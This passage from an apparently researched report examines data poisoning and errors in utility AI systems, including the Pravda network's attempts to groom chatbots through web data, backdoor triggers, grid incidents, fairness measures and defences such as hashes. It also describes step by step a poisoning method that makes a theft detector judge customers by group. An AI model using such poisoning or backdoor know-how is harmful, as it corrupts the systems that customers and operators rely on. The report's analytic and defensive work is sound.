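The result applies most directly to operator assistants built on general language models, such as the one California's grid operator is piloting to read outage reports. The underlying models learn from public text, which anyone can add to.

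It is less clear whether the finding applies to models trained on meter and sensor data. A rare phrase makes a good trigger because ordinary text hardly ever contains it, so extra clean text gives the model few examples that contradict the backdoor. A trigger in load readings has to look plausible to get past basic checks, and ordinary days may contain similar patterns followed by normal outcomes, so more clean data might weaken the backdoor. The infrastructure experiments mostly report the percentage of data poisoned and do not compare data sets of very different sizes, so they can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough.

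250 records would also be a larger share of a small data set. They would make up 2.9% of a year of hourly demand, which has 8,760 records, but only about 0.01% of the 2.36 million customers in the West Java data. An attacker would also have to get into the archive or control 250 meters, which is much harder than publishing 250 web pages.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-documented attempt to influence AI models through public data. Nelly P. (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*. The sites copy material in bulk from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who named the tactic "LLM grooming" wrote only of a potential intent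 to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

Some of the articles have reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is a common source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. It is not yet known whether models have learned from them. The model DFRLab tested was trained on data up to December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

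Material in the archive doesn't necessarily affect the models trained on it. The same model could complete an older article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but could not reproduce any material from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Developers filter and remove duplicates from the data they collect. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a language model whose developers also deliberately excluded the Pravda network from its training data.

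Tests of chatbots have produced conflicting results. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's falsehoods more than 33% of the time, France 24 reported. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) collected 416 answers to 13 prompts from four chatbots. Only 5% supported the disinformation, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while noting that the claim was disputed or unverified. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for including in its count answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Their test was small and covered models that are now old.

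Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations mostly to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that matched stories on the Pravda sites. The chatbots could search the web, so a citation might have come from a live search rather than from training. The test therefore doesn't show that the network has poisoned any model.

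Utility records have a counterpart to data voids. They contain little data on rarely inspected districts and equipment that seldom fails, so a few false records there can have a large effect.

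## Which customers lose when the data are wrong?

Some customers depend on the districts and power lines with the thinnest records. To tell whether its models treat those customers fairly, a utility must first choose how to measure fairness, and reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

### What fairness could mean for a utility

Equal forecast accuracy means that a model's errors are about as large for one group of customers as for another. Unequal accuracy may not hurt anyone when a system operator needs only the total for millions of homes, because random errors on single homes mostly cancel out. Accuracy matters more when the utility uses a forecast to decide something about one home. Suppose a utility pays households to use less on hot evenings and measures the reduction against its own forecast. A home that would have used 5 kilowatt-hours cuts back to 3.5. If the forecast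 was 5, the utility pays for 1.5 kilowatt-hours, but if the forecast was 4, it pays for only 0.5.

Equal wrongful suspicion means that a theft detection model flags the same share of honest customers in every group. The model should also catch a similar share of the thieves in every group, and a measure called the equalized odds difference covers both. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, define it as

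$$\mathrm{EOD}=\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Big|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,S=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,S=0)\Big|$$

For theft detection, Y is 1 for a thief and 0 for an honest customer, Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the customer, and S is 1 or 0 depending on the customer's group. Setting y to 0 gives the difference between the groups in the share of honest customers flagged, and setting it to 1 gives the difference in the share of thieves flagged. The measure is the larger difference, so 0 means both shares are the same across groups and 1 is the worst possible score. A utility can't calculate it reliably from ordinary inspection records, because technicians mostly visit customers the utility already suspects, as they did in Brazil, and nobody knows how many of the others are honest.

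A utility can check whether groups of customers are equally exposed to outages by comparing the share of electricity demand that goes unmet in each group. If one group loses 2% of the electricity it would have used and the whole population loses 1%, that group bears twice its share. The utility can compare costs in a similar way, such as how much each group pays towards the cost of stolen electricity.

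### Why the measures conflict

A model that catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of honest customers in both district C and district D has an equalized odds difference of zero, even if theft is five times as common in C as in D.

| | District C | District D |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Thieves | 100 | 20 |
| Thieves the model flags | 80 | 16 |
| Honest customers the model flags | 45 | 49 |
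| Honest share of flagged customers | 36% | 75% |

Most flagged customers in D are honest, while about two in three flagged customers in C are stealing. To make flags equally reliable, the utility would have to flag fewer people in D, and it would catch a smaller share of D's thieves. When theft rates differ, a useful model can satisfy both standards only if it never flags an honest customer. A third standard is to flag the same share of customers in each district. This model fails that too, because it flags 12.5% of customers in C and 6.5% in D.

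The conflict disappears if the true theft rates are equal. A utility may not know whether they are, because uneven inspections can make theft look far more common in one district even when there is no real difference.

*Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict over payments. A virtual power plant is a company that pays many households to discharge their batteries or use less energy, then sells the combined energy to the market. The paper compares three kinds of fairness: equal prices, equal amounts of energy from each household, and equal net benefit, which is the payment minus the cost and inconvenience of earning it. It proves that enforcing all three at once reduces the company's profit to zero.

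In a simplified model with two types of household, equal prices never helped the less flexible type and could exclude it altogether. The study then used data from a pricing experiment in Norway, where the more flexible households had higher incomes. In one case, full price equality raised households' total benefit by 29% and cut the company's profit by 2.3%, while full equality of net benefit raised the total by 50% and cut profit by 6.5%. An increase in total benefit can therefore go mostly to households that were already better off.

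This economic model of pricing assumes that the company knows everything relevant about each household, so the inequality it describes would persist even with flawless data.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose a utility forecasts demand for 950 urban homes with an error of 5% and 50 rural homes with an error of 25%. The overall error is

$$0.95\times 5\%+0.05\times 25\%=6\%$$

A manager who sees only the 6% has no reason to suspect that one home in 20 has a forecast error five times as large as the others'. If a new version of the model lowered the urban error to 4.5% but raised the rural error to 30%, the overall error would fall to about 5.8%, and the utility would probably adopt it as an improvement. Ordinary training makes the same trade because it reduces the total error, in which each group counts in proportion to its size.

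The choice of unit can also hide which customers get worse forecasts. If a house uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day and the forecast is off by 1, the error is 10%. If a flat uses 4 and the forecast is off by 0.8, the error is 20%, even though it is smaller in kilowatt-hours.

In *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (August 2026), Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues checked whether forecasts were equally accurate for different kinds of household. They trained nine neural-network models on 560 London homes chosen at random from a public data set of 5,561. A commercial classification had sorted the homes into four groups by income, education, age and other characteristics. Each model used four days of readings to forecast the following week.

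| Group | Share of households | Squared error, best model | Squared error, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 39.4% | 0.221 | 0.233 |
| Adversity | 31.9% | 0.104 | 0.108 |
| Comfortable | 27.4% | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| Challenged | 1.3% | 0.134 | 0.192 |

Among the three large groups, the Affluent had the highest error, about twice that of the Adversity group. They also used more electricity, which allows larger absolute errors, so the table doesn't show that their forecasts were worse in percentage terms. The choice of model made little difference to any of these groups.

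The Challenged group matters most for a fairness check, but it contained only 7 households. Its results seem to depend heavily on the model, but the gap between its best and worst models was 0.058, smaller than the standard error of each model's average, which ranged from 0.069 to 0.110. The standard error measures how far chance could move that average. Kavoosighafi and colleagues concluded that the ranking was not stable. The same uncertainty makes it impossible to tell whether the group gets worse forecasts than the Adversity group.

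Their caution is right, although comparing the models home by home might have given a clearer answer than the standard error of each average, since all nine models forecast the same seven homes. A larger sample would have helped more. If the full data set has the same proportions, it contains about 70 Challenged households, and including them all would have cut the standard errors to roughly a third. The researchers took a sample to save computing time, which is sensible for measuring average accuracy but left too few homes to answer the fairness question.

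Overall accuracy would not have revealed a problem in the Challenged group either, because doubling that group's error under its best model would raise the average error across all the households by only about 1%.

A second data set in the benchmark covers 73 American homes. Every model had a squared error of at least 1.28 for town houses, compared with about 0.53 for detached houses, so changing the model would not have closed the gap. Only about 15 of the homes were town houses, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

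Transport forecasts have the same problem. *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (2026) examines demand forecasts for new bike-sharing stations in New York, which have no history of their own. The average error was 0.717 at stations in low-income areas and 0.343 at those in high-income areas, but the comparison covers only two low-income stations and six high-income ones. The researchers report that adding a training term that penalises gaps between income groups narrowed the gap without a substantial loss of accuracy.

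### Homes that send no readings

A forecasting benchmark can only include homes with meters that record their electricity use in detail. At the end of June 2026, 71% of homes in Great Britain had a smart electricity meter that communicated with the supplier, according to the government's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026). Another 3.8% had a smart meter that had stopped communicating or never started, and 25% had an older meter.

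The homes without working smart meters are probably not a random sample. Many of the easiest homes to reach already have one, according to pv magazine's *Stricter rules for energy retailers as UK smart meter deployment slows* (2026). Large suppliers still had 7.8 million traditional electricity meters to replace at the end of 2025, and would have to keep up that year's pace to meet the 2030 target. For now, a model trained on smart-meter data has no data from more than a quarter of homes. The government's bulletin does not break down the missing homes by income or region, so it doesn't show which customers the models miss.

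The chance that a customer's smart meter is not communicating also depends on the supplier. *Smart meter performance*, published by the British energy regulator Ofgem, shows that 98.1% of smart meters at the supplier E were communicating in June 2026, compared with 91.3% at Octopus. An Octopus customer's meter was therefore more than four times as likely not to be communicating.

The official count may also overstate how complete the data are. By that count, 92% of large suppliers' smart meters work, but Citizens Advice (2026), a consumer charity, found that 36% of people with smart meters, or about 6.7 million households, regularly have to submit readings by hand. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the official count is of meters, and many homes have separate ones for electricity and gas. Still, Citizens Advice's *Fully Operational* reports that manual readings have become more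 common even as the official share of working meters has risen. A utility that assumes every meter in "smart mode" supplies complete data could be training on many estimated readings.

Some evidence exists about vulnerable customers, but it covers a small problem. Citizens Advice's *DCC Out-of-Region Communications Hub Installations* (2026) cites Ofgem's estimate that about 46,000 customers in the north have smart meters with communications equipment meant for another region. About 16,000 of them prepay for their energy, and 21,000 are on the Priority Services Register, a list of customers who may need extra help. The two groups can overlap. If a fault cut off these meters, nearly half of the customers affected would be on the register.

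These figures describe the metering system, not harm from an AI model. They show where a model's training data would be missing or estimated.

### Who loses power

Some areas can have more outages than others even when nothing is wrong with the data. Eckstrom, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Outing Power Outages*, collected data on outages from the public map of New York City's utility, Con Edison, between July 2020 and September 2021. They compared the number of outages in each zip code with its median family income. Poorer zip codes had slightly more outages, and those with median incomes above $125,000 had significantly fewer.

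The type of power line seems to explain much of this pattern. Queens and Brooklyn, which have more overhead lines, had about 15,200 and 12,360 outages, while Manhattan had 3,180. The Bronx is mostly low-income, but its lines run underground like Manhattan's, and it had only 3,281. Some of the pattern may also reflect population, because the zip-code comparison used total outages rather than outages per resident. These findings concern the grid itself, but an AI system that planned repairs from the same records would inherit the pattern.

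Eckstrom and colleagues also ranked zip codes by vulnerability so that Con Edison could see which outages were likely to do the most harm. Their index adds seven measures with equal weight, including poverty, the share of elderly residents and the number of young children. Equal weighting is also a judgement, and because the index counts affordable housing twice, by buildings and by units, housing has more influence than poverty.

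In *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when planners spend money according to such an index. A utility may switch off power lines in dry, windy weather to avoid starting a wildfire. Burying the lines removes that need but costs millions of dollars per mile. The researchers simulated five days in June 2021 on an artificial grid modelled on Texas, and used optimisation software to choose which lines to switch off and which to bury with a $1 billion budget.

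The researchers compared several spending plans. Some followed the Justice40 rule, a Biden administration initiative, and directed 40% of the money or of the reduction in lost power to areas that a federal index labels vulnerable. Others minimised lost power for whichever population group was worst off, and all but one of these also followed the 40% rule. The table gives the percentage of each group's electricity demand that went unmet, with a range where the researchers tried several versions of a plan.

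| Plan | Everyone | Indigenous | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bury nothing | 1.22 | 2.52 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| Minimise the total loss | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Minimise the total loss, with 40% for vulnerable areas | 0.35–0.45 | 0.88–1.41 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.34–0.47 |
| Protect the worst-off group, with or without the 40% rule | 0.41–0.53 | 0.75–0.79 | 0.54–0.70 | 0.40–0.54 |

Burying lines helped everyone, but Indigenous residents still lost about three times the average share of their power. When the software minimised the total loss, three of the four versions of the 40% rule made their position worse, and the fourth improved it only slightly. Protecting the worst-off group instead of minimising the total cut that group's losses by at least 19%, but left most other groups with larger losses. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a political choice.

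Pollack and colleagues attribute the failure of the 40% rule to what they call the curse of aggregation. The indices give one label to each census tract, an area with a few thousand residents. Indigenous people make up less than 5% of the population even in the tracts where they are most numerous, so the label mostly describes their neighbours. The 50 rural homes had the same problem, but here the average also determines where the money goes. The rule also appears to have directed money to places where burying lines is expensive or few people live, which reduced the total benefit.

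The researchers replaced the index's national list of climate risks with wildfire risk within Texas, but the index still missed the areas with the most lost power, because changing the risks could not recover information that averaging had removed.

The study's measure also relies on averages. It assumes that each group uses and loses power in proportion to its share of the population at each point on the grid. The Indigenous figures therefore show that Indigenous people live disproportionately in places that lose power, but not whether Indigenous households lose more than their neighbours. The grid was also artificial, and Texas utilities have not traditionally used these shutoffs. The study used no machine learning, but a learned model given one vulnerability score per area would also miss differences between neighbouring households.

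### Poisoning aimed at one group

An attacker could also try to make a model unfair on purpose. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes an attack that makes a model treat groups differently, and it worked even when the attacker could only develop it on a substitute model. In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) attacked models trained to be fair and reduced both their accuracy and their fairness.

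In Chan and Tong's 2025 attack, the attacker trains a stand-in model and finds real records whose predicted outcome differs from the one the attacker wants for that person's group. The attacker adds copies of these records relabeled with the wanted outcome, retrains the stand-in model, and repeats the process until reaching the limit on false records. In a theft detector, this would mean adding "theft" records for one district and "no theft" records for another. Chan and Tong proved that with enough such records, a simple classifier called naive Bayes ends up judging people by their group alone.

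They tested the attack on three public data sets covering credit, drug use and reoffending, with gender as the protected attribute. When they added as many false records as there were real ones, the equalized odds difference rose by between 0.16 and 0.83, depending on the data and the type of model. They suggest that such an attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness. With that many false records, though, accuracy fell by at least 18 percentage points in 11 of the 12 tests, which a utility would notice. A smaller attack would be harder to spot, but it also tends to cause less unfairness.

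No one appears to have published a test of a fairness attack on energy data. The studies of poisoned demand forecasts that Agah and colleagues reviewed in 2024 cover forecast errors but don't compare groups of customers. The results on credit and reoffending show that the method can work on tables of personal records, and a utility's inspection data take the same form. They don't show how much of the inspection data an attacker would need to change.

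A dishonest or prejudiced inspector could do nearly the same thing without knowing any machine learning, by recording theft on weak evidence in one neighbourhood and overlooking it in another. The inspector would then be labelling customers by their group. Many theft detection models use the customer's area as an input, so they can learn the inspector's prejudice directly.

### Do better models help everyone?

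Utilities can reasonably argue that accurate models lower costs for all their customers. Suppose thieves take 10% of the electricity and the utility recovers the full cost from everyone else. Paying customers pay about 11% more than they would without theft. If better detection halves the theft, and the utility or its regulator passes the savings on, their bills fall by about 5%, including the bills of households that no model has assessed.

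Better detection can also protect honest customers from unnecessary inspections. In the West Java campaign, which used a new model, inspectors found no theft on about 3,500 visits. Under the utility's old rules, they would have needed about 58,000 visits to find the same number of thieves, and would have found nothing on some 49,000 of them.

An earlier field test in China gives weaker support. *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data* (2020) reports that the utility State Grid's existing models caught no electricity thieves in Zhejiang province in 2018. Using a new model, staff in Hangzhou inspected 20 customers and confirmed three thieves. That is better than catching none, but with so few inspections the true success rate could be from about 3% to 38%. Staff strongly suspected six more customers but found no clear evidence. Some of those six may have been honest,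 but the inspections did not clear them.

The evidence that household groups share the benefits of forecasting is also incomplete. In the 2026 benchmark, the best neural network's squared error was 31% lower than that from repeating the previous day's demand, and 16% lower than that from a standard statistical method. But the comparison by household group included only the neural networks, so it doesn't show whether forecasts for the Challenged group also improved on the older methods.

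Some benefits go only to customers with working equipment. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Tough new rules force suppliers to fix faulty smart meters* estimates that British households with smart meters saved £700 million on their bills in 2025, or roughly £32 for each of about 22 million homes with smart electricity meters. A home with an old meter gets none of this saving directly, and a home whose smart meter has failed may get little. Since March 2026, suppliers have had to take all reasonable steps to repair faulty smart meters within 90 days, which should reduce the losses from failed meters.

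The strongest results for theft detection are averages too. West Java's 72% success rate would be the same if 95% of visits succeeded 74% of the time and the other 5%, in particular areas, succeeded only 34% of the time. Technicians would then find nothing at two in three of the homes they visited in those areas, and residents there would notice little improvement. The utility could check for such differences using its existing records, which include the address and result of each visit.

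## When do corrupted data threaten the supply itself?

Customers whose own records are accurate can still lose power if errors elsewhere leave the grid short of electricity. A single wrong number rarely causes such a shortage, because engineers design grids to survive the sudden loss of a large power station, and most data errors are smaller than that. An error also has to get past several safeguards before it causes an outage.

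### How a low forecast could cause an outage

Suppose demand this evening will be 1,000 megawatts (MW), and the operator keeps 50 MW of reserve, generation that can increase its output at short notice. A model trained on corrupted records forecasts 970 MW, 3% too low.

Staff may catch the mistake by comparing the forecast with another one, or with demand on a similar day. Forecasting high also helps. ERCOT's day-ahead forecasts are usually higher than actual demand, a spokesperson for the Texas operator told S&P Global (2023). If the operator in this example routinely added 2% to its forecasts, the error would shrink from 30 MW to about 11 MW.

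If nobody corrects the forecast, the operator schedules enough power stations for 970 MW. As evening approaches and measured demand rises above the forecast, the operator can buy power from a neighbouring grid or tell running units to produce more, but it can't quickly start a large unit that it left cold the night before. The reserve covers any remaining gap, which takes at most 30 of its 50 MW, so customers notice nothing and the only harm is a somewhat higher cost.

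Now suppose a cold front arrives early and adds 40 MW of demand in the same hour. The reserve could have covered either error alone, but together they come to 70 MW, 20 MW more than the reserve. The frequency starts to fall. The operator can call on factories that have agreed to shut down in return for payment. If that isn't enough, it has to disconnect other customers to cover the rest of the shortfall, or automatic relays will disconnect them when the frequency drops too far.

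The corrupted forecast uses up 60% of the reserve and multiplies the risk of a shortage. Suppose ordinary forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 MW. With an uncorrupted forecast, demand exceeds the schedule by more than 50 MW in about 0.6% of hours. With the corrupted one, an ordinary error of 20 MW exhausts the reserve, and errors exceed that level in about 16% of hours. This example assumes an average error of about 1.6%, while PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had an error rate of 1.17% for hourly peaks in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error*.

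### Storm Elliott

Very large errors in load forecasts happen more often than a bell curve would suggest. Winter Storm Elliott caused several at once in December 2022. On 23 December, PJM expected a load of about 127,000 MW, but the actual load was about 136,000 MW, the American Public Power Association reported. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers part of the central United States, underestimated its peak load by 9%.

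The main problem was that the data included no comparable conditions. In parts of PJM's region, the temperature fell 29 degrees Fahrenheit in 12 hours on a holiday weekend, breaking a 2014 record of 22 degrees. PJM said its model had no data from such conditions. MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, found no comparable December day in its history. This is sampling bias, which checking for false records would not have revealed.

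In Texas, a fault in how software handled data played a part. On 6 December, ERCOT had upgraded its main forecasting system, which was made by Itron. According to ERCOT, the upgraded system counted the effect of holidays twice. People use less electricity on holidays, so this would make the forecasts too low. Staff discovered the anomaly before the storm. Itron denies that its software was at fault and says ERCOT chose to rely on other forecasts because it had not had time to test the new features.

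The backup system could use only one provider's weather forecasts, and an ERCOT forecaster, Calvin Opheim, said it made larger errors than the Itron models would have. The day-ahead forecast for 22 December was 67,775 MW, 8% below the actual demand of 73,658 MW. S&P Global reports that the double counting contributed to the forecast errors during the storm. Some of the harm may therefore have come from losing the Itron models, even though staff had caught the fault in time.

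Forecast errors contributed to the outages, but the cold also disabled power stations. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly out of service across the eastern grid, according to POWER's *Five Winters After Uri* (2026). Utilities in the Southeast had to cut off 5,400 MW of demand. In that region, Duke Energy Carolinas had underestimated its load by around 10%, according to ScottMadden's *Winter Storm Elliott*. Neighbouring PJM sent power to Duke and to the Tennessee Valley Authority at first, but stopped most of its exports when its own supply became tight.

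### A frozen reading in Europe

In January 2019 a data error and an ordinary disturbance coincided, much as in the reserve example. An automatic controller at TenneT, which runs part of the German grid, compares the measured flows on the power lines between Germany and Austria with the planned flows, and works out whether power stations should produce more or less. At 13:25 on 9 January a telecommunications line failed. The equipment sent a new reading only when the value changed, so the controller went on using its last readings for four lines. Its calculation was soon wrong by as much as 1,000 MW.

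The controller was supposed to have a backup reading for each line. According to *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the system passed on a single frozen value as both the main and backup readings, so the two matched exactly.

Across the continent, the frequency fell by an average of 0.03 hertz, less than the 0.05 hertz drop at which procedures required operators to investigate. Coordinators noticed the next morning, but the control data they collected added up to a small surplus of power, whereas a low frequency means a shortage. TenneT checked its controller that afternoon and the values looked normal.

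At 21:02 on 10 January the error coincided with the dip in frequency that happens most evenings when power stations change their schedules on the hour. The frequency dropped to 49.808 hertz, the largest deviation since 2006. The frozen readings accounted for roughly 0.06 hertz of the 0.192 hertz deviation. An automatic scheme in France then cut about 1,700 MW of demand from industrial customers who had agreed to this in advance. TenneT found the fault the following morning, 44 hours after the line failed, by comparing the controller's inputs with measurements from other locations.

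In a public statement, ENTSO-E (2019) said that security of supply "was never endangered". According to the technical report, however, almost all the fast-acting reserve was in use, and the grid could not have withstood another large disturbance without further measures such as disconnecting customers. The two statements are compatible, since no household lost power and no further disturbance followed. ENTSO-E's later report, *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*, describes such deviations as harmless on their own but risky when combined with another event, such as the loss of a large power station.

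### Voltage, protective equipment and two blackouts

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so a grid with plenty of generation can still fail in one area. Operators look for weak spots with contingency analysis, software that simulates the loss of each important line or power station. This analysis starts from the state estimate, so its results are unreliable when the estimate is wrong.

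On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Earlier that day, false equipment records had disabled the state estimator at MISO, which oversaw the grid in much of the Midwest. The state estimator did not use machine learning.

At about 12:15 the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because its records showed a line as working when it was out of service. An analyst corrected the record and got a good result by 13:00. He had switched off the automatic runs while looking for the fault and forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch. Colleagues restarted them at about 14:40, and the estimator failed again. By then a line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and shut down, but MISO's records still listed it as working. When an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, an operator mistakenly told him it was in service.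 The tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the power failure began to spread uncontrollably.

The false records did not cause the blackout. The official investigation found that the southern Ohio line had no significant electrical effect on the Cleveland area, where the trouble started, and mattered only because it kept MISO from seeing the danger there. Overgrown trees brought down lines in northern Ohio, and the local utility, FirstEnergy, didn't know that its alarm system had failed. By 15:46, the only remedy left was probably to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron. An earlier warning would have given FirstEnergy more options, but we can't know whether it would have used them.

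Protective relays then spread the failure. A relay measures the current and voltage on its own line and disconnects the line when they pass a set limit. It doesn't use forecasts or control-room records, so false data there can't trigger it directly. But it does respond to overloads that better-informed operators might have prevented, and each disconnection pushes more power onto the remaining lines.

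ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes that day's blackout in Spain and Portugal to a combination of factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control, and generators that disconnected as the voltage rose. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the final report's conclusion that the key problem was ineffective voltage control in Spain. False data are not among the main causes.

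The investigators did find missing data. According to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), the owners of some generators that shut down before the blackout had no fault recordings, some clocks were too poorly synchronised to establish the order of events, and the system operator could not fully observe parts of the grid. Local network companies also had no actual production data for generators smaller than 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar panels, according to pv magazine. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026) reports that limited visibility of the grid made the other problems worse.

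In his WattClarity article, Paul McArdle wonders how complete the list of causes can be with so much missing. The gaps would also make it harder to train a model to recognise the start of such a collapse, because some of the earliest shutdowns have no recorded cause.

### Advice and direct control

Spain's grid collapsed too fast for anyone to consider advice. Three groups of shutdowns removed about 2,000 MW of generation in 20 seconds, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The Spanish operator had connected about 58% of its reactors, devices that lower the voltage, but staff switched them by hand and had no time to connect the rest. Automatic load shedding cut off customers, but that corrects a shortage of power and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

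This is an argument for letting software act directly on equipment. CISA and its partners note that some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models on site, for example to balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. But nobody can step in when a fast controller makes a mistake. TenneT's conventional controller acted on frozen inputs for almost two days. A trained controller could also go wrong with accurate inputs, if its training data taught it the wrong response.

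There is little evidence on poisoned controllers. Agah and colleagues describe one experiment on an AI agent that learns to set electricity prices. Poisoning could stop the agent from learning, make it lose money or increase peak demand. Higher peaks would strain a grid, but the harm would depend on how customers responded to the prices and would take much longer to develop than harm from a wrong switching command.

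Advice is safer as long as the person receiving it has other information and enough time to use it. In 2003, operators of neighbouring grids kept phoning FirstEnergy's staff to report problems, but the staff discounted the calls because their own screens showed outdated conditions with no alarms.

False alarms also weaken human judgement. Suppose a detector checks 500 substations once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. That makes 720 false alarms a day, or one every two minutes, and operators would soon stop looking into them. Someone who corrupted the training data to make the detector oversensitive could hide an attack among the false alarms. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators, add to their workload and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. If an alarm automatically disconnects equipment, a false one can interrupt the supply by itself.

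The agencies also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it. Such skills mattered in 2019, when engineers had to phone neighbouring grids, question readings that looked normal and compare them by hand. Engineers who no longer did such work might have taken longer than 44 hours.

### One vendor, many grids

Wind and solar farms in Australia's main electricity market can submit their own output forecasts, which many buy from specialist vendors. On 19 August 2025, a fault at one vendor set the forecasts for many farms to 0 MW, according to WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*. The farms kept generating, but the market operator's software didn't account for this output and scheduled other power stations to meet demand that the farms were already supplying.

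Grid frequency rose to 50.209 hertz on 19 August, according to Corbet's *High level view of some contributing factors to 19 August frequency spike*, and the operator, AEMO, raised its reserve for correcting high frequency from 210 to 400 MW. WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* (2025) says that the frequency stayed above its normal range for about 25 minutes. AEMO's quarterly report, which WattClarity quotes, attributes the spike to an error at a single forecasting provider. The scheduling software accepted forecasts of zero output from solar farms in the middle of the day, although the error was easy to spot. The same error at one farm would have had little effect, but many farms used the same provider.

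Suppose ten utilities like the one in the reserve example, each with 50 MW of reserve, agree to help one another. If each forecast is wrong by 30 MW in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the total error is typically about 95 MW, against a combined reserve of 500 MW. If a faulty update from one vendor makes all ten forecasts 30 MW too low, the errors add up to 300 MW.

An Itron executive told S&P Global that the company's software forecasts about 65% of the peak load across North America's nine grid operators, so a fault in it could affect several of them at once. Poisoned data at one operator would not automatically affect the others, because each runs the software with its own records and settings, and several use more than one system. The greater risk is a corrupted update, or a vendor's model trained on data from many customers.

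Buying from several vendors doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. AEMO found that all its weather providers forecast temperatures that were too high at Adelaide West in extreme cold, according to RenewEconomy's *Dud weather forecasts prove a headache for AEMO*. Providers may use the same weather models and observations. In a July cold spell in Queensland, errors in temperature, cloud and demand forecasts left AEMO short of reserves, and it had to call on emergency supplies.

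### Do engineering margins make this mainly a cost problem?

So far, most data errors have led to extra expense rather than shortages because grids keep safety margins. Errors in Europe in 2019 and Australia in 2025 were large enough to disturb the frequency of a whole grid, and the reserves worked. Texas set a winter demand record during Winter Storm Elliott with a forecast that was 4% too low. Many errors also lead to too much generation, which is safer than too little.

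Bad data in long-term planning can also be expensive. In 2025 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, found a data mismatch in its forecast of future shortages. Utility Dive reported that the corrected figures lowered MISO's rating from high to elevated risk for the next few years. Nobody lost power, but a planner who trusted the original rating might have bought capacity too early.

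Reserve margins offer less protection when the event that corrupts a forecast also reduces the reserve. Winter Storm Elliott raised demand beyond anything in the training data, disabled power stations and left neighbouring grids with little to spare. Operators who size a reserve as if these failures were independent will have too little when they occur together.

Margins also depend on data. In 2026 NERC assessed 33,282 MW of data centres already in operation and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. If many data centres disconnected at once, the grid would suddenly have too much generation, and a reserve meant for shortages would not help. An operator that can't predict how this load will behave can't be sure how large its margin is.

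Judging by these incidents, one modest error on an ordinary day only raises costs. An error threatens the supply when it lasts long enough to coincide with another failure, or when many operators share it. Accidental errors coincide with bad weather by chance, but an attacker with a backdoor like those in the 2026 experiments on local networks could trigger a low demand forecast on one of the coldest evenings. The attacker would still need power stations to fail in the same hours, which severe cold makes more likely.

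The January 2026 storm Fern shows how little spare supply there can be. PJM overestimated its demand during the storm, but grid operators across North America still declared 26 energy emergencies, two of which reached the highest level, one step short of cutting off customers, POWER reported. PJM's load peaked at 140,049 MW on 29 January. If its forecast had been 3% too low at that point, PJM would have had to meet about 4,200 MW more demand than it had planned for.

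## How can corrupted data be caught or made harmless?

Reserves limit the harm from a wrong forecast, but a utility can also try to prevent one by keeping bad records out of the training data, training in a way that limits the effect of a few bad records, or catching a faulty model before anyone relies on it. Each method misses some kinds of corruption, and some also discard good data.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

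A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can alter a file without changing its checksum. A utility can store the hash of an approved training set and recalculate it before each training run to check that the data hasn't changed. A match is weak evidence if an intruder can also replace the stored hash with one calculated from the altered file.

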